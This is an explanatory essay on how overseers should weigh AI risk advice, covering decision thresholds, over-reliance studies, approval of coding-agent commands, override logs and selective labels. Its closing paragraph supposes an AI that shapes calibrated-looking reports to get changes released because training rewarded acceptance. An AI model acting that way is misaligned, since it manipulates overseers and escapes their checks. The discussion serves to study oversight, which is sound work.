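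Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely too much on the AI. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but nearly all of their shortfall from ideal performance came from following it on the wrong questions. The size of that shortfall is uncertain because the main calculation assumes an ideal decision maker who could work out each answer from the information shown. A more cautious calculation supported the same conclusion.

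In another of the experiments, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, giving both a probability and a yes/no answer. No single threshold linked the two, and people did better on the probabilities than on the yes/no answers. Some people therefore judge the risk reasonably well but fail to apply a consistent threshold to it.

### Bias and sensitivity

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, makes a similar split. Let h be the share of correct advice that a person follows and f the share of wrong advice that they follow. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

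sensitivity = z(h) − z(f),

bias = −[z(h) + z(f)]/2.

Sensitivity is zero when someone follows right and wrong advice equally often. A positive bias is a tendency to reject advice, and a negative bias is a tendency to accept it.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied this to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. Those averages imply a sensitivity of only 0.43 and a bias of 0.63, so people could barely tell good advice from bad and mostly kept their own answer.

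The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements, and people's final answers were right in about 52%. With the same sensitivity and the best possible bias, people would have been right in 63%, hardly more than if they had switched to the AI's answer every time. Doing much better requires higher sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 1.5, for example, they could be right in 78%.

Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI decide separately, so that nobody has to judge advice. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. In all ten datasets, this procedure was more accurate than giving people advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

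The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. Their choices were therefore correct in about 62% of disagreements, the same as if they had sided with the AI every time, so on average the procedure may be no more accurate than the AI alone. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Because the procedure is a majority vote, it suits overseers for whom the two kinds of error are about equally harmful. The payments overseer shouldn't release a change just because two out of three judges think it is probably sound.

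### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the AI and an engineer have read the same test results, and each puts the risk of a payments change at 3%. As with the two 30% estimates earlier, shared evidence counts only once, so the overseer should hold the change. If the overseer treats the opinions as independent, the combined odds of a fault, with a base rate of 10%, are

(3/97) × (3/97) ÷ (1/9) = 0.0086,

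or a risk of about 0.9%. The overseer then releases the change, at an average cost of 1.5C instead of C.

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when it makes advice harmful. In their model, a person and an AI estimate a quantity from clues that are all equally informative, and some of the AI's clues are ones the person already has. The person knows how reliable each source is but ignores the overlap. If T is the person's clues plus the AI's plus the value of prior knowledge (also measured in clues), and S is the number of shared clues, the average squared error is

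1/T + 2S/T².

The first term is the error the person would have if no clues were shared, and the second is the penalty for the overlap.

Suppose an engineer is estimating how long a repair will take. The engineer has six clues, and prior knowledge is worth another six. Two thirds of the AI's clues are ones the engineer already has. The table sets the error of the engineer working alone at 100:

| AI's clues | Shared | Engineer with AI, ignoring overlap | Engineer with AI, allowing for overlap | AI alone |
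| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 101 | 97 | 133 |
| 6 | 4 | 96 | 91 | 100 |
| 9 | 6 | 90 | 80 | 80 |

The weakest AI makes the engineer's estimates slightly worse, even though it has a clue the engineer lacks. The middle one improves them. With the strongest, the company would do better to use the AI's estimate alone, unless the engineer learned to allow for the overlap. Amin and colleagues prove that advice always helps in this model if fewer than half of the AI's clues are shared. With the engineer's numbers, once more than three quarters are shared, the engineer with AI never beats the better of the two working alone.

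In the model, people give the AI's opinion its full weight, whereas people in the ten datasets mostly kept their own opinions. These findings are compatible because correlation neglect can make a person too confident when they and the AI agree. Studies of what people do when they disagree with an AI would not detect this overconfidence.

### Probabilities, explanations and verdicts

Evidence is mixed on whether showing people a probability instead of a verdict helps them tell strong advice from weak. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 people visual puzzles and 80 others LSAT questions, in groups of 20. They chose the questions so that the AI was right 60% of the time.

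| What people saw | Puzzles: correct | Puzzles: AI errors corrected | LSAT: correct | LSAT: AI errors corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's answer only | – | – | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 60.5% | 37.5% | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | – | 16.2% | 72.5% | 47.5% |

People got 24.6% of the puzzles right without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, depending on the form of help. The differences between the forms of help were too small to be statistically clear. On the LSAT questions, explanations clearly helped most, and probabilities helped no more than the AI's answer alone. The study chose questions to hold the AI's accuracy at a set level, which may have made its probabilities less well calibrated and so less useful than usual.

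Explanations can raise confidence without improving decisions. In a separate puzzle experiment with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Reading an explanation or seeing a heatmap afterwards left accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but made people more confident.

An AI's verdict can help people decide better than its probability estimate does, if the verdict's cut-off suits the decision. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 149 US loan specialists, who averaged 12 years' experience, to decide whether to approve real loan applications whose outcomes the researchers knew. Each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order. They earned 10 cents for each correct approval or refusal, so the right threshold for approval was a 50% chance of repayment.

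| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the AI's score was above 50 | 74% |
| The score itself, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Nothing | 68% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

Specialists did better with the message "above 50" than with the score itself, and they decided about 7% faster. An ideal user could not do better with the message, because it contains less information than the score. Dreyfuss and Hoong explain the improvement by the way the message groups cases together. A specialist who gives the AI too little weight might refuse an applicant with a score of 55. If the specialist knows only that the score is above 50, it could also be 90, so approval looks safer.

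The cut-off has to be the right one, since messages based on 30 or 70 left specialists about as accurate as they were with no AI. Even with the best message, they were much less accurate than the AI's own score, which would have been right 82% of the time. In this experiment, the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked.

The loan result is a reason to qualify the earlier advice to give every overseer the probability. An overseer who won't apply a threshold consistently may do better with a message that shows whether the probability is above their own threshold, such as "above 2%" for payments, with the probability available beside it. Nobody has shown that the loan result holds at such a low threshold.

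### Approving a coding agent's requests

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, often ask users for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans.

Most commands are safe, so a 97% approval rate isn't a failure in itself. How people respond to a dangerous command is a better test. In a coding study commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

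If users approve about 97% of safe requests and 86% of dangerous ones, their sensitivity is about 0.8 and their bias about −1.5. These estimates are rough because the two approval rates come from different people. Still, the bias is strongly towards acceptance, the opposite of what Berger and colleagues found. People in those datasets had generally formed their own view before the advice could change it, while someone interrupted by a permission request usually has no view.

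The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. But many real users have stopped reviewing commands at all, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. To compare the check properly with human review, an overseer would also need to know how many safe commands it blocks.

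### When false alarms make people stop complying

Most permission requests are in effect false alarms, and people who see many false alarms may stop responding. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, added this possibility to the cost-loss model and found that the best threshold for issuing a warning can then be far above the cost-loss ratio.

Let w be the probability above which a forecaster issues a warning, and r the compliance rate, the chance that a user acts on it. With no warning, the user's average cost is pL. With a warning it is

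rC + (1 − r)pL.

Suppose the forecasts are calibrated and every probability from 0 to 1 is equally common. Writing α for C/L, the average cost as a fraction of L is

J = 1/2 + rα(1 − w) − r(1 − w²)/2.

The 1/2 is the loss if nobody ever takes precautions, the next term is the cost of the precautions, and the last is the loss they prevent. If r is fixed, J is lowest when w = α, which is the ordinary rule.

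Under these assumptions, a share (1 − w)/2 of warnings are false alarms, so raising w makes them rarer. Roulston and Smith first suppose that compliance rises in step, with r = w. Substituting this into J and setting the derivative to zero gives

w = [2α + √(4α² − 6α + 3)]/3.

When α is very small, this threshold is 1/√3, or 58%. It is also 58% for a user with a ratio of 2%, 29 times the usual threshold. The UK Met Office was using a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

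Raising the threshold makes up for only part of the damage from low compliance. With a ratio of 2% and full compliance, the average cost per forecast is about 1C. If r = w, the average cost is 24.5C at the 2% threshold, because hardly anyone responds. It falls to 15.6C at the 58% threshold. Persuading people to respond would save much more than adjusting the threshold.

Roulston and Smith then assume that high probabilities are rarer than low ones and set r = w^λ, where a larger λ means less tolerance of false alarms. For a ratio of 1%, raising the threshold helps most when λ is about 0.2 and high probabilities are nearly as common as low ones. The best threshold is then about 30%, and using it cuts costs by more than half. When the event is rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms, the saving is under 5%, because users respond only to near-certain warnings, which are seldom issued.

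These results depend on several assumptions. Roulston and Smith chose their formula for compliance without measuring compliance, and they say the real relationship is poorly understood. They also assume that users who ignore warnings ignore strong and weak ones equally often, and that users who receive no warning take no precautions.

That last assumption matters a great deal for the payments team. Suppose adviser A's warnings go to programmers, who may release a change anyway, and r is the compliance rate. The expense per 1,000 changes is 5,000C − 4,300C × r if A warns about every change at 10% or above, and 5,000C − 3,300C × r if it warns only at 30% or above. The higher cut-off is better only if it raises compliance by a factor of more than 1.3, for example from 60% to over 78%. But the company could hold every change for 1,000C. The lower cut-off is cheaper than that only if compliance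 is above 93%, and the higher one never is, because it costs 1,700C even with full compliance.

### Evidence for a cry-wolf effect

Findings are mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to real warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that the economists Simmons and Sutter found significantly more deaths and injuries where recent local false-alarm rates were higher. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) describes telephone interviews that linked actual false-alarm rates to people's responses, and a 2019 online survey that found no significant link. People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm, so the official rate may not match the one they perceive.

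In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) varied the number of false alarms in an experiment. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, they followed the advice less when 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms (68%) than when 29 of 45 were (64%). The effect was moderate, but the two false-alarm rates were also close. In *Weathering Climate Change*, farmers who experienced false alarms in an experimental game did worse in later rounds and offered less money for a real forecast service.

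Some effect therefore seems likely, but this evidence doesn't show that compliance falls as steeply as r = w. That formula is not a good reason for an overseer to raise a threshold from 2% to 58%.

Roulston and Smith recommend issuing probabilities, so that the forecaster doesn't have to guess how tolerant users are of false alarms. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* compared probabilities with plain recommendations in an experimental game based on the cost-loss model. Probabilities were better at getting people to act on a danger, partly because a recommendation sounds certain and so loses more credibility after a false alarm. Plain recommendations were better at getting people to carry on as normal, and giving both captured most of the benefit of each.

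### What the interface, training and incentives can change

An interface can do a lot to reduce bias by applying the overseer's threshold for them, asking for their judgment before showing the AI's, and not asking about commands that are almost certainly safe. It can also reduce double counting by marking which evidence the overseer has already seen.

Sensitivity is harder to improve, because people need to know when the AI tends to be right. The interface can show them some of this information. In the hotel-review experiment, Guo and colleagues found a smaller discrimination loss among people who saw the AI's accuracy than among those who saw a heatmap of influential words. People have to learn the rest from experience, which most experiments don't provide.

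Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people working with AI had both explanations and this feedback, they tended to outperform the better of human or AI alone, by 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they fell 0.31 short. The uncertainty interval for the first estimate includes zero, and none of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. It is still plausible that feedback caused the difference, since people who never learn the outcome can't find out which explanations to believe.

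General courses on avoiding bias are less promising. Dreyfuss and Hoong, reviewing earlier research, conclude that such training mostly fails unless it is very extensive, and that any benefits don't carry over to other subjects. Practice on the overseer's own kind of case seems more promising. The payments overseer learns slowly from ordinary work, because only about one in a hundred of the changes released on adviser A's advice is faulty. The company could instead have overseers practise on past changes that include a higher share of faulty ones, as long as it tells them that faults are rarer in real work.

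If overseers expect to be blamed for overriding the AI, a better screen or more practice will not help. Only the company can remove that expectation, by changing what it penalises.

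## Checking afterwards whether deferring paid

A single case can't show whether an overseer was right to defer, because good decisions sometimes turn out badly. A log of many cases can. For each case, the overseer should record:

- the AI's probability, its recommendation and the version of the model
- the overseer's own estimate, made before seeing the AI's
- the action, and the reason for any override
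- the outcome, and how anyone found out about it
- the costs C and L, as the overseer understood them at the time.

An overseer's own estimate can show whether they have information missing from the AI's forecast, but only if they make the estimate before seeing that forecast.

Companies often think they keep such records when they don't. In a survey reported in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), 69% of companies claimed to record their reasons for changing sales forecasts, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

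### What the overrides added

The net cost of the overrides is the cost of the overseer's actual decisions minus what always deferring would have cost. A negative result means that the overrides saved money. Cases where the overseer deferred cancel out, so only the overrides need to be counted. Holding a change that the AI recommended releasing adds C, and saves L if the change is faulty. Releasing a change that the AI recommended holding saves C, and adds L if the change is faulty.

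For the payments overseer's 350 overrides of adviser A's "release" recommendations, the result is −2,400C, the saving calculated earlier.

The company should also compare the overseer with a fixed rule that holds everything above 2%. Suppose an engineer sees A's advice, decides by judgment, and incurs a total expense of 900C. That is 2,200C less than obeying A's recommendations would have cost, but 200C more than following the fixed rule.

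Short logs can be misleading. An overseer who holds 20 payments changes, each with a 10% risk of being faulty, saves 80C on average. But there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 is faulty, and the log would then show a loss of 20C even though every override was sensible.

### Planners who adjust sales forecasts

Some of the best records of overrides come from companies that forecast sales with software and let planners adjust the results. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, studied more than 60,000 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. The working paper behind that study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives these figures for the manufacturers, with errors as a percentage of actual sales:

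| Planner's adjustment | Forecasts | Mean error, before and after | Median error, before and after | Wrong direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Downward | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28% |
| Upward | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34% |

Downward adjustments helped a great deal. Upward ones reduced the median error a little but raised the mean, because some of them overshot badly. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism about things like sales promotions.

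Together, the adjustments reduced the mean error by only 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the improvement would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned upward adjustments. That figure seems to be an average over the downward adjustments alone. Averaged over all the forecasts that planners adjusted, the gain would have been about 9 points, still well above 3.6.

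Larger adjustments were also more often in the right direction. Among the larger half, 74% of upward and 79% of downward adjustments were in the right direction, compared with 55% and 63% among the smaller half. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners need good information before they dare to make a big change, while many small changes are tweaks to show that they are doing their job. Results in an override log should therefore be separated by the direction and size of the disagreement, since an average can hide a group of harmful overrides that would be easy to stop.

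The retailer's planners looked far worse, because their upward adjustments doubled the mean error from 32% to 65%. But they were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than predicting sales, so forecast accuracy was the wrong test of their work. They had also never decided what chance of running out was acceptable, or checked whether their adjustments left them with too much stock. An overseer who thinks a change has a 2% risk but writes "5%" because a fault would be expensive is mixing up a forecast and a decision in the same way, so the log needs a separate column for each.

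Later evidence also shows limited benefit from planners' adjustments. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. It found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, but correcting the adjusted forecasts for the planners' usual bias helped.

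Two studies measured profit, which is closer to what an overseer cares about. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), managers at a car-parts retailer reduced profits overall by overriding a decision tool, but beat the tool on products whose sales were still growing. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* found that a model of salespeople's pricing usually earned more than the salespeople, except with uncommon products and unfamiliar clients. In both cases, people did best where the software probably had the least relevant data.

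AI agents can now make these adjustments too. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) has a language model revise forecasts through a limited set of actions, each backed by evidence. That would make the log easier to keep, but the log is still necessary. *JudgeCast* (2026), which describes another AI system that adjusts forecasts, reports some of the planners' mistakes, including adjusting forecasts in the wrong direction and changing ones that were already close.

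### When the decision hides the outcome

A meteorologist can check every rain forecast because the weather doesn't depend on what people decide, but an overseer's decision often prevents anyone from learning whether a forecast was right. If a bank refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and if a company holds a software change and then rewrites it, nobody learns whether the original would have failed. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective-labels problem, a term from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Medical researchers have long called it verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), because doctors usually give a definitive test only to patients who already seem likely to be ill.

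The problem can make a well-calibrated AI look badly wrong. Suppose the payments team receives 1,000 changes that the AI puts at 10%, and 100 of them are faulty. An engineer reviews them all, catching 90% of the faulty changes and clearing 90% of the sound ones, and the team releases only those that the engineer clears:

| | Faulty | Sound | Share faulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held | 90 | 90 | 50% |
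| Released | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The team sees outcomes only for the 820 released changes. Since 1.2% of these were faulty, the AI appears to have overstated the risk eightfold. If the team recalibrates on this record, it will treat a forecast of 10% as 1.2%, which is below its 2% threshold, and start releasing such changes without review. The next 1,000 would then cost 5,000C, compared with 680C plus the engineer's time under the old procedure. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that such a record measures the risk among cases that a person chose to release, not among all cases.

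The bias disappears if the team decides by the AI's probability alone, but then the team holds every change above the threshold and never learns which would have failed. Suppose A's "10%" group really had a 1% risk. The team would spend 250C on holding 250 changes that would have cost only 125C to release, and it could never discover the mistake from its log. Overstated risks can therefore go uncorrected for much longer than understated ones, which the team would discover when released changes failed.

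Decisions can also change the outcome itself. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) mentions models that predict which students will fail without tutoring. If a student gets tutoring because of the prediction and then passes, the prediction looks like a false alarm even if it was correct.

### Finding out about the held cases

An overseer may not need to know every missing outcome. The payments team's 350 overrides could have changed the company's costs by anything from +350C, if none of the held changes was faulty, to −17,150C, if all of them were. That range is too wide to be useful by itself, but the overrides break even when seven of the changes are faulty. Once engineers have confirmed eight faults, the company knows that the overrides reduced its costs, whatever the other 342 changes would have done.

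If the bounds don't settle the question, the team can test held changes in a copy of the payment system. Testing all 350 would cost 35C, at 0.1C each. Testing a sample would cost less, but the team would have to choose it at random, not by which changes looked suspicious. The team also has to correct the result for the test's own errors. If a test flags 90% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones, the share it flags is 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the true share of faulty changes. So if it flags 18% of the changes, 10% are faulty.

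Releasing some held changes at random gives more realistic evidence but costs much more. Releasing a payments change with a 10% risk costs 4C more on average than holding it. Releasing a tenth of the 350 held changes would cost an extra 240C, most of what A saves the team. Random releases cost less near the threshold, where releasing a change with a 3% risk adds only 0.5C. They are also more useful there, because a small correction to the probability could change the decision.

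Random release is harder to justify when the cases are people. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomised the advice instead of the decision. A judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, made every bail decision but saw an algorithm's recommendation in only a random half of cases. The two halves should contain about the same number of defendants who would behave well if released without cash bail. If the judge releases 30 more of them with the advice, the judge must be imposing needless cash bail on about 30 fewer. Researchers can therefore measure the change in both kinds of error without seeing the missing outcomes, provided the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

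In interim data on 1,891 cases, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judge with the algorithm acting alone. They could calculate only bounds, because when the judge required cash bail and the algorithm would have released the defendant, nobody knows how the defendant would have behaved if released. The bounds favoured the judge for anyone who thinks needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, which corresponds to a threshold of 62% or higher. For new violent crime, the minimum ratio was 0.35 and the minimum threshold 26%. At lower thresholds, the data couldn't show whether the judge or the algorithm was better.

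### Learning from lenient overseers

A lenient overseer sees outcomes that a strict one doesn't. The internal-tool team follows A's recommendations and releases changes with risks of 10% and 30%, so it can use its log to check whether those probabilities are right. If the two teams receive similar changes, the payments team can use this evidence without releasing such risky changes itself. If payments code is more complicated, the evidence may be misleading.

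Courts that assign cases to judges roughly at random avoid that difficulty. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used such assignments in a large US city to estimate how defendants would have behaved if judges had released them all. As a simplified software example, suppose two engineers receive similar changes. The first releases 60% of them, of which 2% are faulty, and the second releases 80%, of which 6% are faulty. A straight line through these two points reaches 10% at a release rate of 100%, so an estimated 10% of all the changes are faulty.

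Angelova and colleagues then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look bad merely for having a different threshold. Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10% beat the algorithm, and in a survey they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, which the algorithm didn't consider.

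A company with enough data should therefore calculate the value of overrides separately for each overseer. An average across all the judges would have justified banning overrides, even by the judges who improved on the algorithm.

The main weakness of this method is that it extends the line beyond the most lenient overseer, where the line might bend. Overseers may differ in skill as well as leniency. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives a hypothetical example in which the judge who finds the most people liable also wrongly blames the fewest. Many studies that compare judges assume this doesn't happen. Angelova and colleagues' method doesn't require that assumption, but its extrapolation has to be right. They got similar results when they drew the line in several ways and when they used bounds.

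### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the payments team has released n changes from one group and none was faulty. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no faults is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Threshold to support | Clean cases needed |
| --- | --- |
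| 10% | About 30 |
| 2% | About 150 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

A team that released 600 changes a month would need more than 40 years to reach the last figure.

Even the 2% threshold may take more than 150 cases to support. If the true risk is 1%, the chance of getting 150 cases in a row without a fault is only 22%. With one fault, the team needs about 240 cases to keep the upper bound at 2%, and with two it needs about 315. A's record of six faults in 600 gives an upper bound just under 2%. The range quoted earlier went up to 2.2% because it allowed for error in both directions, while the rule of three gives only an upper bound.

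A case counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a fault had there been one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked and for how long. If payments faults often take three months to appear, the team can learn very little from last week's releases. The bound is also not an estimate. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make such effects seem more common than they are.

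### When the old record stops applying

The threshold C/L changes only when the costs change. If engineers learn to undo a faulty payments release within minutes, L falls and the threshold should rise. If the system starts handling larger payments, the threshold should fall. Most other changes affect what the AI's probabilities mean.

Suppose the share of faulty changes doubles from 10% to 20%, perhaps because the company has hired many new programmers, and the AI doesn't adjust its probabilities. The average odds of a fault rise from 1:9 to 1:4. If faulty and sound changes otherwise look as they did before, the odds for every change are 2.25 times as high. A change that A rates at 1% then has a 2.2% risk, which is above the payments team's 2% threshold, so the team should hold it. The matching cut-off on A's stated probabilities has dropped to 0.9%.

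| What to watch for | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| A change in the cost of a delay or a fault | Recalculate the threshold |
| More faults than expected among released cases, or a different fault rate in random tests | Recalibrate the probabilities |
| A new version of the AI | Treat it as a new adviser and check it from the start |
| An unfamiliar kind of case | Review or hold, as in the river study, until there is a record |
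| Overrides that used to save money and no longer do | Compare the overseers' reasons with those in older cases |

A new version is hard to check because the old one determined which outcomes the team saw. If the new version estimates a 1% risk for changes that the old one put at 10%, the payments log may contain no outcomes for them. The team should test a random sample of the changes where the two versions lead to different decisions.

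An AI can also cause drift itself. Programmers may learn which kinds of changes it passes and write more of them, whether or not those changes are safer. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that both alter the cases they receive and determine which outcomes anyone observes. Retraining only on accepted cases, which the paper calls a naive solution, ignores the second effect.

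The team needs a rule for when to act on such signs, or it will react to chance. Among 600 releases with a 1% risk each, it should expect about six faults. It would see 12 or more only about 2% of the time, so 12 is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. If the risk had risen to 2.2%, a batch of 600 would have at least 12 faults about two thirds of the time. A single fault should not be a trigger, since almost every batch of this size would contain at least one.

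People react to single failures. Angelova and colleagues found that the weaker judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. This change had no detectable effect on misconduct.

Discarding old records too readily is a similar mistake. Planners at one company that Fildes and Goodwin studied ignored sales data more than three years old because "back then the trends were different", but there was no evidence that they had tested this. An overseer who needs 150 clean cases should check whether the old ones still fit current conditions before discarding them.

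## Very rare losses, and an AI that knows the threshold

The threshold C/L is hardest to use when L is very large compared with C. Suppose a faulty change to the payment system's ledger, its record of who owns what, could cost 100,000C. The threshold is then 1 in 100,000, and by the 3/n bound the team would need about 300,000 clean cases to show that the risk was below that. With 600 clean cases, the risk could be anywhere from zero to 0.5%, so releasing the change could cost between nothing and 500C on average, while holding it costs C. The rule is still correct, but the team can't tell which side of the threshold the change is on.

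### What the cost-loss model assumes

Richardson lists three assumptions behind the model: users can put a price on every outcome, protection prevents the whole loss, and users care only about their long-run average expense. The model also treats each decision as separate from the others. Adjusting the threshold can account for partial protection, but the other assumptions are hard to defend when losses are extreme.

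Nobody has a reliable estimate of the size of a loss that has never happened. If the team estimates L at a tenth of its true value, the team's threshold will be ten times too high.

A long-run average also means little to a company that one loss could bankrupt, because the company couldn't make up for that loss with later savings. Suppose the company releases 600 changes a month, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of bankrupting it. The chance of bankruptcy is about 7% in the first year and 51% over ten years.

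Losses may not be independent either. If the AI overlooks the same flaw in 50 changes, they may all fail in the same week. This doesn't affect the average loss, but it makes a disastrous week more likely.

### Replacing money with utility

Economists deal with dislike of risk by replacing money with utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the user. Let U(x) be the utility of paying x. Holding a change gives U(C) for certain, while releasing it gives U(L) with probability p and U(0) otherwise. The two are equally good when p is

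[U(0) − U(C)] / [U(0) − U(L)],

which is Richardson's threshold for utility. If utility falls in a straight line as expense rises, this is C/L again. For a risk-averse user, each further unit of loss hurts more than the one before, so the threshold is lower. Richardson thinks most users are probably risk-averse.

The effect can be large. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, use a standard utility function with a single number, A, for the degree of risk aversion. With that function the threshold becomes

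(e^(AC) − 1) / (e^(AL) − 1).

The table applies it to both overseers. The first column shows what each level of risk aversion means in practice.

| Most the overseer would pay to avoid a 50% chance of losing 50C | Payments threshold | Internal-tool threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25C (risk-neutral) | 2% | 50% |
| 31C | 1.2% | 49.5% |
| 36C | 0.64% | 49% |
| 43C | 0.07% | 47.5% |

Risk aversion hardly affects decisions about the internal tool, where a change can lose at most 2C. On the payment system, an overseer who would pay 36C should hold every change, because adviser A never gives a probability below 1%. A large company that could easily absorb a loss of 50C has little reason to be that cautious.

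Laugesen and colleagues also generalise relative economic value to relative utility value, which has the same form as V but compares utilities instead of expenses. It equals V for a risk-neutral user who chooses between two actions and, without a forecast, knows only the base rate. They tested it on forecasts of river flow up to 30 days ahead at one site in Australia's Murray–Darling Basin. Risk aversion made little difference to the forecasts' value for a yes/no decision about flows in the top 10%, but for flows in about the top 2%, where the damage was greatest, risk-averse users gained more from the forecasts than risk-neutral ones. A risk-averse payments overseer needs very low probabilities to benefit in the same way, and A can't provide them.

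The river study also found that treating a decision as yes/no can mislead. Some users with expensive precautions would have done better to ignore the second week's forecasts if they could only protect fully or not at all, but the same forecasts helped them when they could choose how much to spend on protection. An overseer may also have options between holding a change and releasing it to everyone.

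Utility describes what a careful person would choose, and Laugesen and colleagues acknowledge strong evidence that people often choose differently. Utility also doesn't help with the ledger, where p is unknown. Risk aversion only lowers the threshold even further below any value the team's record could support.

### Prohibitions and mandatory review

For such cases a company might replace the threshold with a fixed rule, such as "never release a ledger change on the AI's advice alone". The rule doesn't require an estimate of p, and it costs little if it covers few changes. If 5 payments changes in every 1,000 affect the ledger, holding all 5 costs 5C. With 600 clean cases as evidence, releasing them could still cost up to 2,500C on average. A fixed rule is also harder to weaken gradually than a threshold, because it applies even if someone argues that today's probability is slightly lower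 than yesterday's.

The main argument against prohibitions is that holding isn't always safe. A ledger change might fix a security flaw that criminals could use to empty accounts. Both actions then carry an extreme risk, and a prohibition rules one out without comparing the two. Prohibitions also tend to be extended to more cases. One that covered every payments change would cost 1,000C and make the AI useless to that team.

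Mandatory review still allows a change to be released, but ordinary reviews may not provide enough evidence to justify release. If the risk that a ledger change is faulty could be as high as 0.5%, reducing it to 1 in 100,000 takes evidence that is about 500 times as likely with a sound change as with a faulty one. A clearance from the engineer described earlier is only 9 times as likely with a sound change. Three independent clearances would be enough, but clearances from three engineers on the same team are unlikely to be independent.

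Reducing the loss is often easier. Suppose the team can release the change to 1% of customers first and withdraw it if anything goes wrong. If a fault would show up in that group, the most the team can lose at this stage is about 1,000C, and the threshold rises to 0.1%. One clearance is then enough to justify the trial. For the ledger, it is probably best to ban only releases made on the AI's advice alone, allow changes that go through review and a staged release, and name someone who can make exceptions for urgent fixes.

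### Calibrated advice can still steer the overseer

So far we have assumed that the AI reports whatever it knows. An AI might instead choose its reports to get as many changes released as possible, perhaps because training rewarded it whenever people accepted a change. Checking its calibration might not reveal this.

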